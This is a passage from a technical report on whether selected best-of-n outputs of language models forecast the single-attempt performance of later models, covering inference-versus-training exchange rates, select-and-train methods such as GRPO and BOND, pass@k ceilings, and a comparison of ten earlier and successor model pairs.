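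Their experiments also show that the rate depends on more than the amount of training computation. The same training budget can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. On a set of simple reasoning questions, a 37-million-parameter model with about 27 samples reached 57.9%, while a 901-million-parameter model reached 18.4% with the same inference budget, which was enough for about one sample. A forecaster therefore needs to know both the size of the successor's training budget and how the developer will divide it.

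### Rates for reasoning models

Recent estimates mostly concern models that reason at length before answering. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by training computation and compared how many tokens the best in each group used to reach a given score. To get 70% on GPQA, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as one order of magnitude of training replacing 1.4 orders of inference, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders.

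This factor of 14 differs from a matching n because it counts tokens, which include longer reasoning as well as any repeated attempts. A model can use earlier reasoning to correct itself, which independent sampling doesn't allow. The groups also contain different models from different dates, so part of the difference may come from better training methods. A cleaner comparison in the same study is between two OpenAI models released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model was trained with nine times as much computation and scored higher at every token budget. It also gained five times as much as the smaller model from each extra token on SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, but gained less than the smaller model on tau2-bench, an easier test.

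Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve of scores against pretraining computation for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining would match the scores of the reasoning model o1. On GPQA, o1 performed like a version of GPT-4o with about nine times the pretraining computation. Across the mathematics and science tests and model pairs examined, estimates ranged from no gain to a 100-fold gain, with a central value of about tenfold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking for longer and training to reason each contributed about half of the gain.

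The gain was much smaller on other kinds of task. About a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and a creative-writing test showed very little. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found a case, on general multiple-choice questions, where extra inference saved no training. An ordinary model with seven billion parameters matched a reasoning model with three billion, with a fifth of the training computation. Reasoning models' answers were also 7 to 15 times as long as those of ordinary models of the same size.

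### Why an old rate may not fit the next model

The published rates are too far apart to average. In Cobbe and colleagues' result, using a trained verifier to choose among 100 samples is worth about a 30-fold increase in model size. At AlphaCode's rate, where three orders of magnitude more sampling are worth one order of magnitude more training, 100 samples are worth about five times the training. On the hardest problems in Snell and colleagues' study, they are worth very little. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters, guided by a reward model, beat one with 405 billion on 500 problems from MATH. The best search method in that study depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, also found that no method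 was always best when they tested eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems. None of these studies measured a rate for poetry, and the weak results on creative writing are a reason not to apply a rate from mathematics to it.

Even on a single task, the rate at which samples substitute for training can change as models improve. In Roberts and colleagues' formula, a given number of samples always lowers the loss by the same amount, while the part of the loss that training can remove keeps shrinking. Suppose that part halves with each tenfold increase in training computation, and that 100 samples lower the loss by 0.25. For a model with 1.0 of removable loss left, those samples are worth a 2.6-fold increase in training computation. For a model with 0.5 left, they are worth a tenfold increase, and for one with 0.25 left, no finite amount of training can match them. A rate calibrated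 on the first model would be badly wrong for the third, even though the same formula and constants apply to both.

Extra search can also become worth more training as a program gets stronger. Villalobos and Atkinson studied programs that play the board game Hex and search through possible moves before choosing one. Weak programs needed 1.6 orders of magnitude of extra search to replace one order of magnitude of training. For strong programs, 1.1 orders of magnitude of extra search replaced 1.6 of training. When play was nearly perfect, neither could replace the other.

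Better training methods also change the rate, because they change how well a model performs for a given amount of computation. Cobbe and colleagues extended their single-attempt curve and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. Two years later, *TinyGSM* passed 80% with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and a verifier of the same size. The model's single-attempt score of 68% was itself far above what the earlier curve implied for a model that small.

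Estimates of how fast training algorithms improve vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about three or four a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, estimates a factor of 60 by tracking the model that reached each level with the least training computation. If selection is worth ten times the training computation, a developer could match it without using more computation after about two years of threefold annual improvement, or about seven months of 60-fold annual improvement.

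A forecaster can reduce these errors by calibrating on the two most recent models from the same developer, with the same kind of task and the same selector. But two models give only one earlier step from which to predict the next. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) reviewed the evidence and found that it did not establish a common exponent or a balance between model size and inference that holds everywhere. For now, a forecast based on an exchange rate should give a range of successors, which may have to span a factor of ten or more in training computation.

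## How training turns selected outputs into typical ones

Developers often use extra samples to carry out extra training, although an exchange rate treats the two as separate ways of getting better output. They sample an existing model many times, keep the outputs that score best, and train the next version to produce outputs like them. If the training worked perfectly, the next version's first attempts would match the earlier version's best outputs. The forecast would then be correct because developers had aimed for that result.

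### The select-and-train loop

For a model that writes poems, the procedure goes as follows.

1. The developer collects many prompts and draws, say, 100 poems for each from the current model.
2. A quality classifier scores every poem.
3. The developer keeps the top poem for each prompt and discards the rest.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the kept poems become more probable.
5. The adjusted model replaces the old one, and the loop starts again.

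The developer pays for the 100 samples once, and every later user benefits from them with a single request.

The simplest version is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on only the selected outputs. As in pretraining, this raises the probability of each token given the ones before it. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem once in 50 attempts. About two of 100 samples will be right, and the developer trains only on those. A model that learned to imitate them perfectly would solve that problem every time. It would improve on new problems only to the extent that the right solutions share features that also help there.

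Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) worked out in *BOND* what a model has to learn for one attempt to be as good as best-of-n. Selecting the best of n poems multiplies each poem's probability by n × u^(n−1), where u is the poem's rank from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). This factor is the density given earlier for the winner's rank. The table shows it for poems of different ranks.

| Poem | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
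|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |
| Better than 90% of the others | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.003 |
| Better than 99% | 3.9 | 13.8 | 37 |
| The very best | 4 | 16 | 100 |

Training a model to match the best of 100 of its poems therefore makes its very best poems 100 times as likely, but makes poems better than only 90% of the rest over 300 times less likely.

A developer can train towards this target in two ways. The first is to imitate the selected outputs, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. This teaches the model every kind of selected output but can leave it producing too many mediocre ones. The second is to rank the model's outputs against samples from the earlier model and reward high ranks, which tends to concentrate the model on a few kinds of output. Sessa and colleagues combined the two methods and tested them on summarising news articles with n = 8. An equal mix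 came close to the best-of-8 distribution by both measures. It also raised the ranks of the outputs about as much as the second method alone, while imitation alone lagged behind.

Repeating the loop multiplies the effect. If a model has already learned best-of-n, taking the best of n outputs from it is equivalent to taking the best of n² from the original model, so seven rounds of best-of-two amount to best-of-128. The selection bits add up over the rounds, as they do when a person selects in stages. This assumes that each round copies its target exactly and that the selector stays reliable, but with a large n, the model eventually exploits the selector's mistakes.

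### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, developers mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, and an answer key or test suite gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then computes for each attempt

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

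Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It therefore reinforces a right attempt more strongly when few others in its group are right. If one attempt in a group of eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong attempt gets −0.38. If seven are right, each of them gets only 0.38.

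When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens on exactly the problems a model would have to learn to solve to extend its range. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight contains a success less than 1% of the time. A forecaster who draws 1,000 samples can see that solution, but the developer's training run may never sample it.

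### The starting model as a ceiling

The most influential study of what this training adds is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after it. The study tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, and other Qwen-based models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures. It drew up to 1,024 samples per problem and plotted pass@k for both versions of each model.

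The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On MinervaMath, a problem set from the work on Google's Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems, a 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23.

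Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. They tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on 500 from MATH.

| GRPO training steps | Omni-MATH test, one attempt | Omni-MATH test, 256 attempts | MATH, one attempt | MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
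| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

If this pattern is general, the earlier model's pass@k is a ceiling for its trained version. A model's score on one attempt can't exceed its own score on 256, so whenever the starting model is ahead at k = 256,

trained pass@1 ≤ trained pass@256 ≤ starting pass@256.

After 450 steps, the Omni-MATH figures are 28.3%, 63.9% and 69.1%. The second inequality is plausible because the training method reinforces only solutions that the model has already produced.

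The ceiling was far above the result, however. As a point estimate, the starting model's best-of-256 score of 69% would have been 41 points too high. The gap was over 40 points for all six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried. Training for longer hardly narrowed it, because most of the later improvement was limited to problems the model had practised. Between steps 150 and 450, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on the test problems.

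### How many samples a round of training is worth

Some published pass@k curves show the matching n, the number of samples the earlier model needs to equal the later one's first attempt. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 MATH problems. The table's post-training scores come from GRPO, except on MinervaMath, where they come from a variant that puts more weight on wrong answers.

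| Test | Before training, 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | After training, 1 attempt | Matching n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 76.2% | 83.8% | 77.5% | 3 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 38.5% | 47.5% | 39.6% | 3 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 34.8% | 45.3% | 39.4% | 3 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 11.4% | 16.0% | 10.8% | 2 |

The whole training run improved the model's outputs as much as using a perfect selector to pick the best of two or three samples. For this model, a forecaster would have needed to look at the best of three outputs, and a forecast based on the best of 100 would have been far too optimistic.

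*KARL* (2026) reports a larger gain from three rounds of reinforcement learning on GLM 4.5 Air, which the researchers trained to work as a knowledge agent. Afterwards, its average score on one attempt equalled the starting model's best of eight, and its best of two exceeded the starting model's best of 16. The researchers take this as evidence that the model learned abilities its predecessor lacked. But a model that had learned only to reproduce its predecessor's best-of-8 output on each attempt would also match the predecessor's best of 16 with two attempts, because 2 × 8 = 16. Only the amount by which the trained model exceeded that score is evidence of new abilities.

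The same arithmetic gives a larger number for *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. The trained model solved 88.2% of the test problems with eight attempts at each, while the model before reinforcement learning solved 85.7% with 256. Selection alone could account for this only if training had made each attempt as good as the best of more than 32 attempts by the earlier model.

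### Gains outside the starting model's reach

Liu and colleagues argued against the ceiling in *ProRL* (2025), soon after Yue and colleagues proposed it. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, *ProRL* claims that prolonged training across diverse domains extends what a model can solve. Several studies from 2026 also report solutions that the starting model did not find.

In the specification experiment, with 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 33 problems that its predecessor did not, and missed one that its predecessor solved. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective and produced a model that solved every problem the starting model and a GRPO-trained version had solved, plus three more. The starting model assigned low probability to the new model's solutions.

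Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that some problems their starting model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable early in ordinary training. The model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so overall pass@256 still fell. Part of the reason is that a problem the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of practically 100%. Further practice on it can't raise that figure, but can narrow the range of answers the model gives. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder tests. These problems could only teach the model to avoid its usual wrong answers, which left more probability for other answers.

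Cai and colleagues addressed the problem of groups with no success in another way, by adding solutions from a stronger teacher model. In each of three rounds, they selected 20 problems near the edge of the model's range, added the teacher's solutions, and then continued with GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed to solve within 256 attempts, but lost 38 that the starting models had solved. A few examples can therefore extend a model's range, but because these came from a teacher, samples from the starting model could not have shown what they would add.

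### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how many samples make a fair test. In Yue and colleagues' curves, the starting models often caught up only after tens or hundreds of samples. A study that stops at 16 or 32 may therefore report that training expanded a model's range when more samples would have shown the curves crossing. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), for example, found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on grade-school mathematics, whereas after supervised fine-tuning it only sharpened existing abilities. Yue and colleagues also applied it directly in their mathematics tests, but the starting models scored higher at larger k. The specification experiment is harder to dismiss on these grounds, although its gap was still shrinking, from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256.

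A solution that never appears in 256 samples may just be rare, so some problems will seem to be gained or lost in training by chance. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, checked for this with 20 publicly released models and the models they were trained from. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved when each model had eight attempts. After Yang took more samples and read the answers, only five still looked like real gains in physics. Most of the others were either solvable by the starting model too or explained by chance or the form of the answer.

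Correct answers reached by bad reasoning could also inflate the starting model's score at large k and create a false ceiling. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the starting model had one for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but they show no sign that the starting models won by guessing. The curves crossed in the same way in programming, where passing a whole test suite by luck is nearly impossible.

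Limits on answer length can make a gain look like a new ability. A reasoning model that runs out of tokens before it answers scores zero, and training can teach it to finish in time. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, Yang attributed 82% of the change in scores to finishing in time. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models closed most of the gap without further training. Yang also tested ProRL v2, a released model from the same line of work as ProRL. On physics, at the length limit used in its training, finishing in time accounted for its whole gain by the main measure, though a stricter comparison also showed some gain in reliability. ProRL v2 extended the range of problems solved by 6.7 points if those on which the starting model ran out of tokens count as unsolved, so whether prolonged training adds new abilities depends partly on whether finishing an answer counts as one.

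The length of training alone doesn't explain the disagreement. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, more steps lowered pass@256. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' experiment, average pass@256 on two hard tests fell from 75.2% to 70.6% between the 5th and 20th pass through the data, while pass@1 rose by only 0.4 points. Across Yang's 20 models, the number of training steps had almost no correlation (0.13) with how many new problems a model reliably solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that 2,000 further steps raised single-attempt accuracy from 30% to 41%. But the same study also examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training, and the starting model solved all of them within 64 samples. If ProRL's longer training did extend the range of problems its model could solve, the variety of its training problems or the details of its method probably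 mattered too.

The kind of task has a clearer effect. Yue and colleagues tested problems that a model answers in one go, and suggested that training on tasks with many rounds of interaction might produce something new. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, using agents that write code, call tools, query databases or cross a simulated frozen lake. The trained agents stayed ahead as k grew.

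The trained agents weren't better at each step. Placed in the same situation as the starting model, a trained agent chose the better action only 47% of the time in programming and 43% on the frozen lake. Training had mainly taught it to recover from mistakes. After a deliberately inserted mistake, it chose the better action about two thirds of the time and finished the programming task in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. When the agents had few turns, this advantage shrank and sometimes reversed.

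The starting model assigned the trained agent's individual actions nearly the same probability as its own, but the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of all its steps. On one set of tasks, the trained model's successful runs were about 10⁹⁹ times as probable under that model as under the starting model. Much of that factor may reflect wording, since many differently worded runs would also succeed. Still, the starting model can often take each individual step of a long task yet never complete the whole task in any feasible number of samples, so its best-of-n results can't serve as a ceiling on later models' performance on such tasks.

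### Lost variety and forgotten solutions

Training a model to produce its best outputs more often usually reduces the variety of its outputs. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, observed this during supervised fine-tuning of two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. Checkpoints saved later in training had higher pass@1 but lower pass@k than earlier ones. Over 100 samples per problem, the later checkpoints gave fewer distinct answers and used fewer sequences of calculations, until most of the probability lay on a single line of reasoning.

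Dang and colleagues also analysed a simplified model of reinforcement learning with several equally good strategies and one bad one. Whichever good strategy happens to earn rewards first becomes more probable, so the model samples it more often and it earns still more rewards, until the model uses only that one. A penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this collapse, but it only preserves the starting proportions among the good strategies and doesn't add variety.

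The loss matters because different problems need different strategies. Suppose a model uses algebra and casework half the time each, and algebra solves 90% of problems while casework solves the other 10%. The model scores 50% on one attempt and almost 100% on ten. Training on successes pushes it towards algebra, which succeeds more often. Once it uses algebra 99% of the time, it scores 89% on one attempt but only 91% on ten. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) develops a general model of this kind, in which problems share a set of strategies and training shifts probability between them.

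The narrowing is not inevitable. Dang and colleagues averaged the parameters of an early and a late checkpoint, and the resulting model had both a high pass@1 and a high pass@k. When they fine-tuned a larger model on a broad collection of reasoning examples, pass@k kept rising, but more slowly. Since narrowing is still usual, a forecaster may see little improvement from extra samples of a model that has already had a lot of this training, even though its developer holds an earlier checkpoint that would improve more.

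Training can also make a model fail questions it once answered correctly. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) saved eight checkpoints during each of several training runs and had each checkpoint answer every question once, without random sampling. On OlympiadBench, between 15% and 19% of the questions had a right answer from some checkpoint but a wrong one from the last. On MATH-500 the range was 6% to 30%. The highest figure, 56%, comes from GPQA and is weak evidence of forgetting, because the final model scored only 25% there, the same as guessing among four options. Eight independent guesses would include the right answer 90% of the time.

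Some of the forgetting in the other tests must also be noise, because a model that is equally likely to be right or wrong on a question will flip between checkpoints. Li and colleagues could still use the effect to solve over 19 percentage points more of the AIME 2024 problems, by spreading 64 samples over the eight checkpoints instead of drawing them all from the last.

Models can forget during training, so a selected output may not be a minimum for what later models produce. A successor can be better on average and still fail on a prompt for which its predecessor once produced something excellent. Li and colleagues found that OpenR1-Qwen-7B scored 56.6% on OlympiadBench, up from 42.5% for its starting model, but got 9.2% of the questions wrong that the starting model had answered correctly. A forecast of average quality over many prompts can still be correct despite such losses, but they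 make it impossible to promise that one particular poem's quality will become standard for its prompt.

### Same base or new pretraining

How well this mechanism supports the forecast depends on which model the successor is trained from. If a developer further trains the same pretrained model (the base model), samples from the base model show much of what that training can reinforce. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and found that those with a higher pass@k beforehand generally did better afterwards. The study suggests using pass@k to predict whether reinforcement learning will improve a model, as a test that needs little compute. This is close to the forecast itself.

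When a successor of this kind answers in one go and learns only from its own attempts, pass@k at large k has usually been a ceiling on its success rate. A point estimate needs a much smaller n, which was between two and eight in the mathematics and agent experiments above. A forecaster would do best to take n from the developer's last round of training on similar tasks. The released model's best outputs may understate what a fresh run from the base model could reach, because the released model has often been through some of this training already.

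A successor pretrained from scratch has different parameters and has usually been trained on different text. The older model's failures do not limit it, and the older model's successes carry over only if the developer puts the selected outputs into the new training data. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly distinguishes reinforcement learning without outside exploration, which redistributes probability among outputs a model can already produce, from training on a teacher's outputs, which can add new ones. Yue and colleagues observed the second effect when they tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Its pass@k was well above the original's at every k they tested.

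Developers can train a new model to imitate selected outputs from an old one. Those outputs then support a forecast that the new model will typically do at least that well, but they don't set an upper limit, because the rest of its training can improve it further. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) measured how much other training stages can matter, in an artificial setting where the researchers controlled all the training data. With the same total computation, adding a training stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in the training data. A forecaster can't predict such a change in the developer's method from the older model's samples.

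## Past selected scores set against the models that followed

When developers announce a model, they sometimes give two scores for the same test, one for a single attempt and a higher one for a selection from many attempts. Comparing the selected score with the next model's single-attempt score shows how well the first would have predicted the second. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues, who predicted the pass rates of larger models, also found that the probability a model assigns to correct worked solutions was a stable predictor over long ranges, but they did not test selected scores. Announcements and test records contain enough figures to make the comparison for at least ten pairs of models.

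### Ten pairs of models

Six pairs take their earlier scores from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1. OpenAI tested GPT-4o, o1-preview (an early version of o1) and o1 on AIME 2024 and GPQA, using both single attempts and a majority vote over 64 samples. On AIME, it also used a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 o1 samples per problem. The table uses o3-mini on its "high" setting as o1's successor, with scores from the *o3-mini* page of Kris Yotam's wiki.

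Two pairs consist of Claude models tested on SWE-bench Verified. Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation that leaves out results with parallel sampling.

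The last two pairs use FrontierMath, which has 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, and 290 in Tiers 1–3. The answer key is the selector, so a problem counts as solved if any run solved it. For Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times and reported the successor's score in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. For Tier 4, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the two runs of GPT-5 Pro, and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the run of GPT-5.2 Pro.

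The error is the selected score minus the successor's single-attempt score, in percentage points. A selected score within five points of the successor's counts as a good estimate. One that is more than five points lower counts only as a lower bound on the successor's score, and one that is more than five points higher counts only as an upper bound.

| Test | Earlier model, one attempt | Selected score | Successor, one attempt | Months (approx.) | Error | Held as |
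|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | GPT-4o, 9.3% | 13.4% (vote of 64) | o1-preview, 44.6% | 4 | −31.2 | Minimum |
| AIME 2024 | o1-preview, 44.6% | 56.7% (vote of 64) | o1, 74.4% | 0 | −17.7 | Minimum |
| AIME 2024 | o1, 74.4% | 93% (top-ranked of 1,000) | o3-mini, 87.3% | 5 | +5.7 | Ceiling |
| GPQA | GPT-4o, 50.6% | 56.1% (vote of 64) | o1-preview, 73.3% | 4 | −17.2 | Minimum |
| GPQA | o1-preview, 73.3% | 78.3% (vote of 64) | o1, 77.3% | 0 | +1.0 | Estimate |
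| GPQA | o1, 77.3% | 78.0% (vote of 64) | o3-mini, 79.7% | 5 | −1.7 | Estimate |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 63.7% | 70.3% (ranked parallel attempts) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77.2% | 7 | −6.9 | Minimum |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77.2% | 82.0% (parallel attempts) | Claude Opus 4.6, 81.4% | 4 | +0.6 | Estimate |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | GPT-5, 29% | 46% (any of 32) | GPT-5.4 Pro, 50% | 7 | −4 | Estimate |
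| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | GPT-5 Pro, 13% | 17% (either of 2) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 31% | 4 | −14 | Minimum |

The selected scores differed from the later models' scores by 10.0 points on average, with a median of 6.3, and most were too low. Half were correct only as lower bounds, four were good estimates, and one was an upper bound.

In all ten pairs, the earlier model's selected score was closer to the successor's score than its single-attempt score was. A forecast of no improvement, which is the single-attempt score itself, would have been off by an average of 16.4 points. That forecast is easy to beat, though, because every successor improved. The selected score comes closer unless it exceeds the successor's score by more than the successor gained.

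*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) provides a more demanding comparison, predicting a new model's scores on many tests from its score on one. For eight models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, the median error was between 6 and 12 points. The selected scores were about as accurate without any information about the new model, but ten pairs are too few to rank the two methods.

The forecast was furthest off when the developer changed its training method. OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length, and GPT-4o's 64 answers could not have shown how well that would work. Majority voting was also a weak selector, because it finds a right answer only if the model gives that answer more often than any other. GPT-4o's samples probably contained right answers to more than 13.4% of the problems, so the first row tests voting as much as the forecast.

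The size of the forecasting error can depend heavily on the test. o1-preview's selected score, taken from a vote over 64 answers, was 17.7 points below o1's score on AIME and one point above it on GPQA. GPQA was easier to forecast because o1 scored only four points higher than o1-preview there, compared with 30 points higher on AIME.

The GPQA score of 78.3% for o1-preview may also be a mistake. Voting raised the model's score by 0.1 points in physics, 0.3 in chemistry and 7.8 in biology. Only 19 of the 198 questions are on biology, so the overall score with voting should have been about 74%. That would change the error from +1.0 to −3.1, which is still within the margin.

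The claim that a successor will at least match the selected score failed for three of the ten successors. Two of them missed by a point or less, which amounts to a few questions. The third was o3-mini, a small model that OpenAI built to be cheaper than o1, so it is not an obvious test of what a stronger successor would do. The opposite claim, that the selected score is a ceiling, failed for the other seven successors, five of which exceeded the score by more than five points.

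All ten pairs come from tests with an answer key or a test suite, so they don't provide an error rate for poems or pictures, where people disagree about which selector to use.

### How to make a pair fit

The table gives one selected score for each earlier model, but a developer or forecaster could usually have reported several. Epoch AI's runs of GPT-5 show how much the choice of score matters, because they include a score for every doubling of the number of samples.

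| Runs of GPT-5 per problem | FrontierMath problems solved, Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Which later model counts as the successor is also a choice. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 at 40%. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 50%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 87% by June 2026 on a revised version of the test, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The next table gives the error for each combination of earlier score and successor, and also includes the 57% that Epoch AI's pooled runs of various models had reached by October 2025.

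| Selected score | Against 40% (end of 2025) | Against 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | Against 87% (Claude Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, best of 4: 39% | −1 | −11 | −48 |
| GPT-5, best of 32: 46% | +6 | −4 | −41 |
| All models, 127 runs: 57% | +17 | +7 | −30 |

Pairing four samples with the end of 2025 gives an error of one point, but another pairing of the same four samples gives an error of 48 points. Someone could therefore choose a pairing to support or dispute the claim that selection predicts progress.

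The choice of selector also affects whether a past score looks too low or too high as a forecast. On AIME, o1's majority vote of 64 samples scored 83.3%, four points below o3-mini, while the top-ranked of 1,000 samples scored 93%, 5.7 points above o3-mini. CometAPI's *OpenAI Unveils o3 and o4-mini* (2025) gives 96.7% for the full-sized o3, 3.7 points above even the 1,000-sample score. That figure probably belongs to a version OpenAI previewed in December 2024, not the model it released in April 2025.

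OpenAI's results for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, show an even wider spread. OpenAI trained a version of o1 for the contest and let it submit 50 programs per problem, the same limit as for human contestants. Choosing the 50 at random from the model's samples would have earned 156 points on average. Choosing them using public tests, model-written tests and a learned scoring function earned 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, the model earned 362, above the gold medal threshold. A successor scoring anywhere from 156 to 362 could therefore match some selected result of this one model.

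A forecaster can avoid this by deriving the rule from one pair and applying it to the next. The two Claude pairs allow a small test. Selection added 6.6 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, and its successor gained 13.5, about twice as much. Selection added 4.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so doubling would predict a gain of 9.6 and a score of 86.8% for its successor. Opus 4.6 scored 81.4%, so Sonnet 4.5's selected score of 82.0% was a closer forecast than the doubling rule's.

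The rule did badly because it ignored time. The first gain took about seven months and the second about four. If the predicted gain is reduced in proportion, it becomes 5.5 points, which gives a predicted score of 82.7% and an error of 1.3 points. One success with a correction chosen after the result was known is hardly evidence, but it suggests that a rule for predicting later performance from selected scores should include the months between models.

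These records also suggest how many samples a model would have needed to match a later one. In Verdent's coding agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 81.2% with three, almost exactly the score of Opus 4.6. GPT-5 needed between four and eight samples to match the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. These counts are close to those in most of the experiments on smaller models, where two to eight samples matched a round of further training. But GPT-5 would probably never have matched GPT-5.4 Pro, even with more samples, since Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's score would level off below 50%.

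### Why the errors may be wrong

The ten pairs overlap, so they provide less evidence than ten independent trials would. Eight involve OpenAI models, o1 appears in four, and all the selected scores for AIME and GPQA come from a single announcement. Some pairs also skip a model. Claude 4 came between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5.2 came between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

Developers also choose which selected scores to publish. A developer that wants to show a model's potential will pick a large number of samples, and has no reason to publish a selection method that didn't help. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports a headline GPQA score of 84.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, obtained with the equivalent of 256 samples and a learned scoring model. Users could not get this result because Anthropic did not offer parallel sampling with the released model.

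Some published scores don't make the selection clear. Anthropic's page *The best AI for developers* gives the selected score, 70.3%, beside Claude 3.7 Sonnet's name. A reader who took it for a single-attempt score would calculate a gain of 6.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the like-for-like gain was 13.5. SWE-bench's leaderboard mixes simple agents with systems that make several attempts and review them, so a trend through its top scores already includes some selection.

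### Changes in the test

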